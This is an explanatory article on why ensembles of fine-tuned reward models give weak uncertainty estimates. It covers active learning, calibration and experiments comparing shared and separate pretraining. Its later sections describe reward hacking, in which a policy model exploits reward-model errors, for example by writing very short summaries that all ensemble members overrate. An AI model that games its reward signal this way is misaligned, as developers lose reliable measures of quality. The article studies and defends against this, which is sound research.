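# Why ensembles of fine-tuned language reward models give weak estimates of their own uncertainty

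## Reward models, ensembles and what disagreement is meant to measure

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to give a text a score that predicts human preference. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Errors in the scores carry over into the finished assistant, so its quality depends heavily on the preference data.

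Those data are expensive to collect. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimated that 100,000 comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. Hurrying the labelers can make the data worse. Gleave and Irving cite an earlier project that gathered 60,000 comparisons but produced a summarizer that copied the first sentences of each article, apparently because labelers short of time treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

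Many labels teach a reward model very little because it would have predicted them correctly anyway. A reliable estimate of which pairs the model can't yet predict reliably would let people spend their time labeling those. The usual way to get one is to train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and look for inputs on which they disagree. It is much less clear whether this works when all the members start from the same pretrained network.

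### From a pretrained network to a score

Developers build a reward model from a pretrained language model, called the backbone. They replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with a head, a small layer with random starting weights that outputs a single number. The backbone converts a prompt x and a response y into a vector, called the embedding. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers usually take this vector at the final token of the text. The head then converts the embedding into a reward, r(x, y). Fine-tuning adjusts the head, and often the whole backbone, on preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred.

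Since the labels are comparisons, training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

p(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Write y⁺ for the response that the labeler preferred and y⁻ for the other. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

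loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A lead of 3 for the preferred response costs about 0.05. The same lead for the wrong response costs about 3.05.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant C(x) to all the rewards for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Training doesn't determine C(x), so each ensemble member can end up with a different value. Suppose one member gives two responses the rewards 1 and 0, while another gives them 6 and 5. Both predict a probability of 0.73 that the first response is preferred, so they agree completely about the preference. Yet the standard deviation of their raw rewards is 2.5 on each response, which looks like severe uncertainty.

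Disagreement computed on uncentered rewards is hard to interpret. One remedy is to measure disagreement on reward differences or preference probabilities, where the constant cancels. The other is to center the rewards by adding a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss. This penalty pulls the two rewards of a pair toward values equal in size and opposite in sign, so both ensemble members in the example would move toward 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, describes centering as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

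### Ignorance and noise

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels. Preference labels contain a lot of noise because reasonable annotators can disagree. If half of all readers prefer a terse summary and half prefer a detailed one, the correct predicted probability that a reader prefers either one will still be 0.5 after another ten thousand labels.

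A single reward model can output 0.5 for either reason. Deep ensembles are a general method for telling the two apart. The researcher trains the same kind of network several times from different random starting weights, sometimes on resampled data, then averages the predictions and treats their spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Many settings of the weights fit a finite training set about equally well. These settings should give the same prediction where the data determine the answer and different predictions elsewhere. Gleave and Irving describe ensembles as a strong baseline in a variety of applications, but note that they have been criticized on both theoretical and empirical grounds.

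Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, supplied the score that much later work uses. They wanted the input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this directly means estimating the entropy of a distribution over a huge number of parameters, and updating the model for every possible answer to every candidate question. But the information that a label carries about the parameters equals the information that the parameters carry about the label, and the second quantity needs only predicted probabilities. For an ensemble whose members predict p1, p2 and so on, it is

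mutual information = h(average of the p's) − average of the h(p)'s

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome: 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero at certainty. The first term is the total predictive entropy. The term subtracted from it is the expected entropy, which stands for aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder stands for epistemic uncertainty. Houlsby and colleagues named the score BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. They also extended it to preference pairs by working with the difference between two hidden scores, which sidesteps the problem of the constant.

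Take five members and two preference pairs.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.74 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Variance of the predictions | 0 | 0.08 |

On pair B the members' own entropies are 0.47, 0.88, 1, 0.88 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.74. Subtracting this from the 1 bit of entropy in the ensemble's average prediction leaves 0.26 bits. The average prediction is the same for both pairs, so it can't distinguish them, but BALD selects pair B for labeling. Variance favors the same pair. A label with probability 0.5 has a total variance of 0.25, and on pair B 0.08 of that is between the members and 0.17 is within them.

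Reading pair A as a "noisy label" assumes that the members have learned how readers judge it. Five members that had learned nothing about the pair might also all output 0.5, and five with the same misconception might all output 0.9 on a pair that real readers split evenly. Mutual information is zero in each case, because disagreement doesn't reveal shared error, the part of the error that is the same in all members. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) also criticize the formula itself in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, arguing that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

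Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce. In one example, all the training data come from a region where labels are coin flips, while in another region a hidden bit fixes every label. No amount of data from the first region reveals the bit, but a single label from the second does. The uncertainty about the bit is a lack of knowledge, yet more data removes it only if some of the data come from the second region. For someone buying preference labels, this is, if anything, a reason to choose them carefully.

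Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of this problem. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because every member converged on the same hedged prediction. This result assumes that training drives all members to one best predictor, which may not happen when a reward model is fine-tuned briefly on one data set. For linear models that fit a fixed data set exactly, Young proves that the spread depends on the scale of the random starting weights, which is not much more reassuring. Practical ensembles fall between these two cases.

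### Choosing what to label

Active learning uses a model's outputs to choose which examples get labeled. A typical loop trains the model on a few labeled pairs, computes a score for each pair in an unlabeled pool, sends the highest-scoring pairs to people to label, and trains again. The selection rule is the formula that uses uncertainty estimates to choose the pairs.

One of the oldest rules is query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992. Several models vote on the label of each candidate, and the learner queries the candidate with the most even vote. Houlsby and colleagues pointed out that a vote discards how confident each member is. Members at 0.49, 0.49, 0.5, 0.51 and 0.51 split their vote as the members on pair B do, although their mutual information is only about 0.0002 bits. Committee voting performed poorly for this reason on an artificial data set with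 a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes, and so did picking the points with the highest total entropy. BALD computed on an ensemble is query by committee with probabilities instead of votes.

Any rule for selecting which examples to label has to beat random selection, which takes almost no computation and on average gives a representative sample of the pool. Houlsby and colleagues found that BALD made significant gains over random selection on classification tasks and three preference tasks, though it sometimes did badly on the first few queries. Their models were Gaussian processes, which are much smaller than language reward models and define an explicit distribution over functions.

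Random selection is harder to improve on with pretrained language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with active selection in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Across four models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, active selection brought negligible gains in win rate, and each round of selecting and updating took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, on harmlessness data. In that case, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.55 points with random selection under one judge, because some runs collapsed, but did not fall with active selection.

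However, the study selected the prompts on which the language model's responses had the highest entropy, then took the pairs from those prompts with the widest gap in implied reward. It did not use ensemble disagreement. A wide gap means the model already ranks one response well above the other, so these pairs are close to the opposite of pair B. The study is therefore good evidence that random choice is strong, but it reveals little about ensembles.

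### Calibration, rank correlation and gain over random

Researchers check uncertainty estimates in three ways, and a good result on one is easy to mistake for a good result on the others.

If the ensemble's predicted probabilities are calibrated, labelers should prefer the first response in about 70% of the pairs where it predicts 0.7. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. *RewardUQ* adds that each preference pair should enter twice, once in each order, because which response comes first is arbitrary.

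Rank correlation with error measures how well disagreement tracks the ensemble's errors. The researcher ranks the pairs by how much the members disagree, ranks them again by how far the average prediction is from the true probability, and compares the two orders. A value of 1 means that disagreement sorts the errors perfectly, and 0 means that it carries no information about their order. A single human label is only a yes or a no, so it doesn't reveal the true probability, but experimenters can use a simulated labeler whose probabilities they know.

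Gain over random measures how much an uncertainty estimate helps in choosing which examples to label. The researcher trains one model on examples picked by the selection rule and another on the same number of randomly chosen examples, then compares them on held-out data. Both models should use the same method, because otherwise a gain from a better model could be mistaken for a gain from better data selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports this comparison for several methods. Deep ensembles performed clearly better with active selection than with random selection. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off and treats the runs as an ensemble, showed no such gain.

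Good calibration implies neither of the other two results. Suppose an ensemble predicts a 0.7 probability that labelers will prefer the first response in each of 1,000 pairs. The true probability is 0.7 for 500 pairs, 0.5 for 250 and 0.9 for 250. Labelers will prefer the first response about 700 times, so calibration is perfect even though 500 of the predictions are off by 0.2. Active learning needs to find those 500 pairs. The members might disagree on exactly those pairs, on exactly the other 500, or on none, and the calibration error would be the same because its formula does not include disagreement. Young's collapsed ensembles are an extreme case, since they pass every calibration check with almost no disagreement between members.

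An ensemble can also do well on rank correlation but poorly on gain over random, or the reverse. The pairs with the largest errors may be unusual ones whose labels don't improve the model's predictions on other pairs. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that BALD was often a worse estimate than predictive entropy of how much uncertainty further data would eventually remove, but still chose better training data. They explain this by saying that BALD tracks how much the model will learn from the next label, which is what matters when labels arrive a few at a time.

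When choosing pairs to label by their uncertainty works no better than choosing them at random, the cause is unclear. The uncertainty estimates may be poor, the selection rule may make bad use of good estimates, or the pairs may all be about equally informative, so that no rule could beat random selection. Gleave and Irving tested one ensemble of reward models for summaries and found good calibration, a weak rank correlation between uncertainty and error, and no gain over random selection.

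## The 2022 test on summary preferences

Gleave and Irving had good reason to expect a gain, because disagreement between reward models had already helped other researchers choose what to label. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to move simulated robots and play Atari games by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behavior. They trained three small networks to predict the answers, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

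Christiano and colleagues then ran the same system with randomly chosen pairs. By Gleave and Irving's count, choosing pairs by variance made better use of the labels in about three quarters of the tasks. But Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and noted that it made performance worse on some tasks.

A year later, several of the same researchers worked on *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The team went back to picking clips at random because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed down the training of the reward model.

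The early experiments also had two advantages that a test on language would lack. The networks were tiny (two layers of 64 units for the robot tasks) and started from random weights, so little besides the training data made their predictions agree. And when Christiano and colleagues compared selection rules, a program generated noiseless labels from the task's true score.

### Building the ensemble

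Gleave and Irving used small versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They started every member of an ensemble from the same pretrained network, added a new head to each, and fine-tuned the whole network.

Members differ because each head starts from its own random weights and each member learns from its own version of the data, a technique called bootstrapping. For each member, a separate coin flip decides whether each comparison counts double or not at all, and the result stays the same in later passes over the data. Each member therefore learns from about half of the comparisons, and any two members share about a quarter of the full set. By the end of training, the members' weights tend to differ in all layers, but they can still produce nearly the same predictions.

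The preferences came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. Gleave and Irving had 92,858 of these comparisons for training, 33,083 for validation and 50,719 for testing. They also tested on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, to see how the models performed on a kind of text that was not in the fine-tuning data.

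These labels are noisy. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and that the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The reward models did worse than that even after training on all the data:

| Backbone | Agreement with labelers, Reddit test | Agreement with labelers, news test |
|---|---|---|
| 117M | 60.7% ± 2.1 | 58.7% ± 3.6 |
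| 417M | 61.8% ± 3.0 | 61.4% ± 5.0 |
| 1.3B | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 65.9% ± 3.3 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs. Stiennon and colleagues' own 1.3B reward model scored between 57.4% and 67.5%, depending on which summaries it compared, so poor training is unlikely to explain what followed.

### Choosing 4,096 labels

For the active learning experiment, Gleave and Irving treated the training comparisons as if nobody had labeled them yet. The 417M model drew 16 comparisons at random, chose one, and only then received the label that a person had given it. It repeated this until it had 4,096 labels, which means that it looked at about 65,000 candidates in all. Gleave and Irving ran this with five random seeds and compared random choice with three selection rules:

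- Least confidence takes the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
- Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.
- Maximal variance takes the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most.

None of them significantly outperformed random choice on the Reddit test set, the validation set or the news summaries. The same was true in runs with only 1,024 labels.

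The failure of least confidence is the easiest to understand, because the rule doesn't separate noise in the labels from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Gleave and Irving suspect that noise varies so much between pairs of summaries that it masks the epistemic uncertainty. The rule would then select pairs for labeling where the preference is close to random.

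The failure of Thompson sampling is weak evidence about the ensemble, because the method was a strange choice for this task. It is designed to find the best option while still learning about the options, so it favors high rewards over uncertain ones. It also compares rewards across posts, although training on preferences leaves an arbitrary constant in the rewards for each post.

Maximal variance matters most here. It uses probabilities, where the constant cancels, and is essentially the rule Christiano and colleagues had used.

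### The oracle experiment

Even this failure doesn't prove that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor. To examine the estimates alone, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a model whose probabilities they knew. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train one reward model on the full set of human comparisons. This is the oracle, and its probabilities now count as the truth.
2. Draw new labels from the oracle for a subset of the data. If the oracle gives the first summary a probability of 0.7, that summary wins with probability 0.7.
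3. Train the ensemble on these labels.
4. On each test comparison, measure how far the ensemble's prediction is from the oracle's.
5. On the same comparison, compute the variance of the members' predictions.
6. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between error and variance across all the comparisons.

The measure of error in step 4 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the oracle's probability is q and the ensemble's is p, then, with the oracle as the reference, it is

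error = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If the ensemble and the oracle both predict 0.5, the error is zero, even though any guess about a label will be wrong half the time. If the ensemble predicts 0.5 but the oracle gives 0.7, the error is 0.12 bits, and if the oracle gives 0.9, the error is 0.53 bits.

The ensemble doesn't choose its own training data in this experiment, so neither a bad selection rule nor a pool of equally informative comparisons can explain a low correlation. Gleave and Irving score the predictions against the known true probabilities, so noise in the labels doesn't count as error.

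A weakness of the method is that the oracle is itself a fine-tuned language model, so any misconception it shares with the ensemble is counted as correct. Disagreement within the ensemble might track errors about real readers' preferences less well than errors about the oracle's.

### A correlation of 0.36

The correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so Gleave and Irving write that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error, though strictly this is the variance in how the comparisons rank by error. Larger backbones did modestly better than smaller ones. Bootstrapping raised the average correlation slightly, but the confidence intervals with and without it overlapped, and the number of members mattered more.

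Suppose we pick two comparisons at random and predict that the ensemble has the larger error on the one where its members disagree more. If variance and error follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, this prediction is right about 62% of the time at a correlation of 0.36 and about 58% at 0.25, compared with 50% for a random guess.

The averaged predictions were well calibrated, and larger models and more data improved the calibration further. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), the podcast host Filan asked Irving whether this contradicted the weak correlation. Irving answered that calibration concerns total uncertainty, while the correlation concerns only the epistemic part. The ensemble accurately estimated how often it would be wrong overall, but it failed to separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to noise.

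Gleave and Irving think the low correlation of 0.36 largely explains why active learning failed. They argue that the selection rule alone is unlikely to be at fault, since it had worked for Christiano and colleagues. But what Ibarz and colleagues reported about the same rule weakens this argument.

If there was no gain at all, the poor uncertainty estimates were probably not the only cause. Under the bell-curve assumption, the comparison with the highest variance out of 16 would on average be at about the 68th percentile for error when the correlation is 0.36, and at about the 63rd when it is 0.25. Random choice would give the 50th percentile, and a perfect ranking would give the 94th. So even these poor estimates should have directed labels toward comparisons that the ensemble was getting wrong.

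A correlation of 1 is also not a realistic target, because even an ensemble whose uncertainty was exactly right would, by chance, make small errors on some of the comparisons where it was unsure. Suppose each error is a random draw from a bell curve, the ensemble's uncertainty matches the width of every curve, and the widths typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The rank correlation would then be only about 0.45. Nobody knows how much the true uncertainty varies between summary comparisons, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap between 0.36 and 1 is due to flaws in the ensemble.

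### The conjecture about shared pretraining

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members made similar predictions because they all started from the same pretrained network. In their account, fine-tuning needs few labels because each model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members close to each other. If this is right, the members' disagreement is uninformative for the same reason that fine-tuning needs few labels.

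The paper presents this as a conjecture, and its experiments don't test it, because none of the ensembles had separately pretrained members to compare with those that shared a starting point. The small effect of bootstrapping fits the idea, since members trained on different halves of the data still produced much the same uncertainty estimates. But any network learns much the same thing from either random half of a large data set, whatever its starting weights.

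### Other explanations

Noise in the labels could account for much of the active learning result without any reference to pretraining. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, asked when choosing the least confident examples saves labels. Their answer covers logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They define data efficiency as the number of random labels needed to match the accuracy from one chosen label, and under certain assumptions they find that it lies between

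1 / (4 × error rate) and 1 / (2 × error rate)

where the error rate is the one that the classifier ends up with after plenty of data.

A label at predicted probability p carries information about the classifier's weights in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p is 0.5. Least confidence gets close to 1/4 with every label, while random choice gets the average over the pool. If most predicted probabilities are near 0 or 1, that average is tiny and random choice wastes nearly all its labels. If almost all are near 0.5, the average is already close to 1/4, so least confidence can improve little on random choice.

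Mussmann and Liang found a correlation of 0.79 between data efficiency and the inverse of the error rate on 21 real data sets. Where the error rate was below 10%, active learning needed at most a third as many labels as random sampling. The 417M reward model had an error rate of about 38%, for which the formula gives a data efficiency of 0.66 to 1.32. The true data efficiency can't be below 1, because p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4. At best, active learning would need about a quarter fewer labels than random sampling.

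The formula is only a rough guide to what a fine-tuned language model would do, and it doesn't cover selection by variance, which might do better because it selects on a different criterion. Still, it suggests that a gain would be hard to find on summary preferences.

A reduction in the number of labels needed would also have been hard to detect on summary preferences. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised a reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. A selection rule that halved the number of labels needed would therefore be about 1.1 points ahead of random choice at the same budget, and one with a data efficiency of 1.32 would be about 0.4 points ahead. Gleave and Irving's confidence interval for the fully trained 417M model on Reddit summaries was plus or minus 3 points. Stiennon and colleagues measured the gain from doubling between 8,000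 and 64,000 comparisons, and it may well be larger below 4,096. But if the intervals in the active learning runs were similarly wide, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction that would be useful to a developer.

The fixed pool of comparisons may also have hidden a gain. Gleave and Irving point out that their models could choose only among existing summaries, and that newly written pairs might have been more informative. Clarke's Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), shows how much the pool can matter. Clarke tested seven possible reasons why Christiano and colleagues' results had been so mixed, using ensembles of five small networks that started from random weights.

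In CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, four selection rules based on the ensemble's predictions did no better than random choice. The task needed only about 30 labels, and Clarke suggests the uncertainty estimates were still poor at that stage. To check that the ensemble wasn't broken, Clarke filled half of each pool with copies of a single pair of clips. Random choice then wasted many labels on the copies, but BALD, the mutual information score that Houlsby and colleagues introduced, was hardly affected.

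Clarke then tried a four-by-four grid with a goal and a square of lava. About 95% of the clips from an agent moving at random contained neither, and only about 1% reached the goal. In this test, BALD and selection by the spread of the predictions needed fewer labels than random selection, though the result comes from three runs. Clarke concluded that active learning helps when informative examples are rare but still common enough to appear among the candidates.

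In CartPole, active learning failed to beat random choice even though the networks had no pretraining. This weakens the case for the conjecture about shared pretraining but doesn't refute it, since an experiment can fail for more than one reason. A failure to beat random choice is therefore not, on its own, good evidence that ensemble members are too similar.

Gleave and Irving also name the narrowness of their task as a limitation. The Reddit posts cover many topics, but judging short summaries is a much more uniform task than judging open-ended conversation, so choosing training examples at random may work unusually well. They suggest estimating an upper bound on how much choosing examples could help by repeatedly adding whichever ones most improve accuracy on held-out data. If even that barely beat random choice, no uncertainty estimate could have succeeded.

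Later work makes it less likely that summaries were a special case. Oh and colleagues found that random choice remained competitive with active selection on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, though their selection rule used no ensemble. This was also true when OpenAI's GPT-5 models supplied the labels in place of weaker judges, so noisy labels may not be the main obstacle either. Oh and colleagues think random choice does well because of what the models already know from pretraining and the variety of their responses. If they are right, pretraining undermines active learning by leaving less to gain from careful selection, whether or not ensemble members agree too much.

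The correlation rose modestly as model size increased from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. But three sizes are too few to predict the correlation at 70 billion parameters, and even the largest model tested is small for a language model.

The weak correlation in the oracle experiment is better evidence of a problem with the ensemble itself than the lack of gain from active learning, though it doesn't show the cause. A strong random baseline, noisy human labels and a fixed pool could each help explain the lack of gain. None of them explains the weak correlation, because the oracle experiment involved no selection and scored the ensemble against known probabilities.

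### How Irving read the result, and the proposed remedies

In the interview with Filan, Irving called the paper "a partial negative result" and one of the team's first attempts at the problem. The team had spent much of its time defining the two kinds of uncertainty, which left less for improving the results. Asked why ensembles work elsewhere but not here, Irving said that the shared starting model confounded the comparison "a bit", but was not confident that it was the only cause. This answer is more cautious than the paper's discussion, which moves from the conjecture to doubts about building everything on one large pretrained model.

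The paper proposes several remedies:

- Pretrain several smaller networks separately and build one ensemble member from each.
- Build uncertainty into pretraining itself, for example with dropout.
- Use a hypermodel, which learns to turn random noise into the weights of a network and so can generate as many members as anyone wants.
- Fine-tune only the bias terms, a small fraction of the parameters, so that many more members fit into memory.

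The last two are ways to get far more ensemble members. Gleave and Irving guessed from the upward trend that thousands might be enough, but whether that is true depends on why the members agree.

Storage and compute seriously constrain all of this. Irving gave the example of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a fifth of it for each ensemble member means storing 14 billion parameters, or 28 gigabytes, per member and 280 gigabytes for an ensemble of ten. Separate pretraining takes far more compute, since every member needs its own full training run, but it is the remedy that tests the conjecture most directly. If members with different pretraining still disagree in uninformative ways after the same fine-tuning, the shared starting point was not the main problem.

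## Shared and separate pretraining compared

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the comparison needed to test Gleave and Irving's conjecture about shared pretraining. They built some reward models from a single pretrained network and others from networks they had pretrained separately. Their main concern was reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors instead of writing better responses. Averaging several reward models protects against this only where their errors differ, so they measured how much of the difference between reward models comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

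The networks were T5 models, an older Google design. The team pretrained five from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and determined which web text each network was trained on, because no run was long enough to cover the whole dataset.

The team then fine-tuned each network five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these models. The members of a finetune ensemble share one pretrained backbone and differ only in fine-tuning, while each member of a pretrain ensemble has a separately pretrained backbone.

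There were three tasks. The first used the Reddit summary comparisons that Gleave and Irving had used, and the second used human preferences between an assistant's replies in a dialogue. The third was to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source, which the models learned from labels on single examples, not from preference pairs.

### Equal accuracy, different scores

On held-out data of the kind they were trained on, the 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate:

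| Backbone | Summaries | Dialogue | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770M | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3B | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The ranges are standard deviations across the 25 models. From these figures alone, a developer would conclude that the choice of pretrained network hardly matters.

The differences appear on unfamiliar text. Researchers call this underspecification. A training procedure reliably produces models that do well on held-out data, but the data don't determine how those models behave on other inputs. Optimizing a language model against a reward model tends to produce such inputs because it pushes responses away from those that people labeled.

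To measure the differences, Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model usually overrates this response, because most responses that come first out of, say, 64 do so through both their quality and an error in their favor. A second reward model will score the response lower to the extent that it doesn't share the error.

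Call two reward models siblings if they share a pretrained network and strangers if they don't. For 3B models choosing among 64 summaries, the average scores of the chosen summary were:

- 2.881 from the reward model that chose it
- 2.631 from that model's siblings
- 2.349 from strangers

Without any selection, all three averages were 0.673, so the gaps after selection measure exaggeration. The gap is 2.881 − 2.631 = 0.250 using models that share pretraining, and 2.881 − 2.349 = 0.532 using separately pretrained models. A finetune ensemble therefore detects about 47% of the exaggeration that a pretrain ensemble detects. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.532 turns an even choice into a 63% preference.

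The same calculation for every size, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue, gives:

| Task and backbone | Exaggeration siblings reveal | Exaggeration strangers reveal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 0.077 | 0.283 | 27% |
| Summaries, 770M | 0.163 | 0.559 | 29% |
| Summaries, 3B | 0.250 | 0.532 | 47% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 0.128 | 0.357 | 36% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 0.157 | 0.329 | 48% |
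| Dialogue, 3B | 0.196 | 0.330 | 59% |

The ratio barely depends on n. For the 3B summary models, it is 43% at n = 2 and 47% at n = 64. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the ratio is also the share of a pretrain ensemble's variance that a finetune ensemble would show.

This is good evidence for the conjecture, since the models with shared and separate pretraining had the same architecture, the same preference data and almost the same accuracy. But it also limits the conjecture, because fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model still produced some informative disagreement. In the largest dialogue models, it produced more than half as much as separate pretraining did. Separately pretrained models probably miss some exaggeration too, because they learned from the same labels.

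### Does the problem shrink with scale?

On both tasks the ratio rises with model size, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has only one pretrained network to work with. Eisenstein and colleagues stress that the gap between reward models that share pretraining and those that don't persists in larger models. They are right, although on dialogue the gap narrowed from 0.229 at 220M to 0.134 at 3B. On summaries it rose from 0.206 to 0.396, then fell to 0.282.

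Reward models that shared pretraining also chose the same response more often than models pretrained separately. When choosing among 64 summaries, two 3B models agreed 43.3% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26.2% if they did not, compared with 1.6% by chance. At 220M the figures were 58.9% and 30.3%, so agreement was much lower between the larger models with shared pretraining but changed little between those pretrained separately. On dialogue, agreement fell from 54.8% at 220M to 46.6% at 3B with shared pretraining and rose slightly, from 31.8% to 34.5%, with separate pretraining.

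A higher ratio therefore isn't necessarily an improvement. It can rise because models that share pretraining differ more from each other, or because separately pretrained models differ less, in which case separate pretraining offers less benefit. Here, most of the change came from the models that share pretraining.

Three sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and each had only five pretraining runs. The fine-tuning learning rate was also the same at every size on these two tasks, so part of the rise may reflect how far fine-tuning moved each network rather than the number of parameters.

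### Better choices from more varied members

The extra variety improved the responses the ensembles chose. For each prompt, a reward model built on the larger T5-XXL compared the chosen response with one from the unoptimized language model. When 3B reward models chose among 64 summaries, the win rate (the share of prompts on which the chosen summary scored higher) was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90.0% for a pretrain ensemble. The finetune ensemble thus gained 2.0 percentage points over the single model, while the pretrain ensemble gained 4.7.

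On dialogue with 32 responses, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, so the finetune ensemble achieved 2.6 points of the 3.7-point gain in win rate. This is consistent with the higher ratio for dialogue in the table above.

The T5-XXL evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a second evaluator, Google's PaLM 2, which they prompted to compare responses but did not train on that data. Ensembles also did better than single models on both tasks under this evaluator. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better on summaries, but the differences between types of ensemble were not significant on dialogue.

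Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it can move the language model much further from its starting point. Developers usually limit this with a penalty on the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one. The evaluator's average score for the 220M dialogue models shows what happened when the team halved the weight of the penalty:

| Reward used in training | Penalty weight 0.05 | Penalty weight 0.025 |
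|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble (mean) | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble (mean) | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three rewards led to worse responses under the weaker penalty, but quality fell far less with the pretrain ensemble. With 3B reward models, the finetune ensemble came much closer to the pretrain ensemble. At a penalty weight of 0.01, the scores were 2.25 for a single model, 2.56 for a finetune ensemble and 2.65 for a pretrain ensemble.

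On the factual consistency task, ensembles helped only a little and the type of ensemble hardly mattered. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this is because every model rewards very short summaries.

### Exploits that all the members reward

Very short summaries are one of five reward hacks that separate pretraining did not prevent. These hacks were found by looking for sharp differences between the optimized outputs and both the starting model's outputs and the labeled data. Each hack was then tracked through reinforcement learning, with a pretrain ensemble of 770M-parameter reward models and with each member alone.

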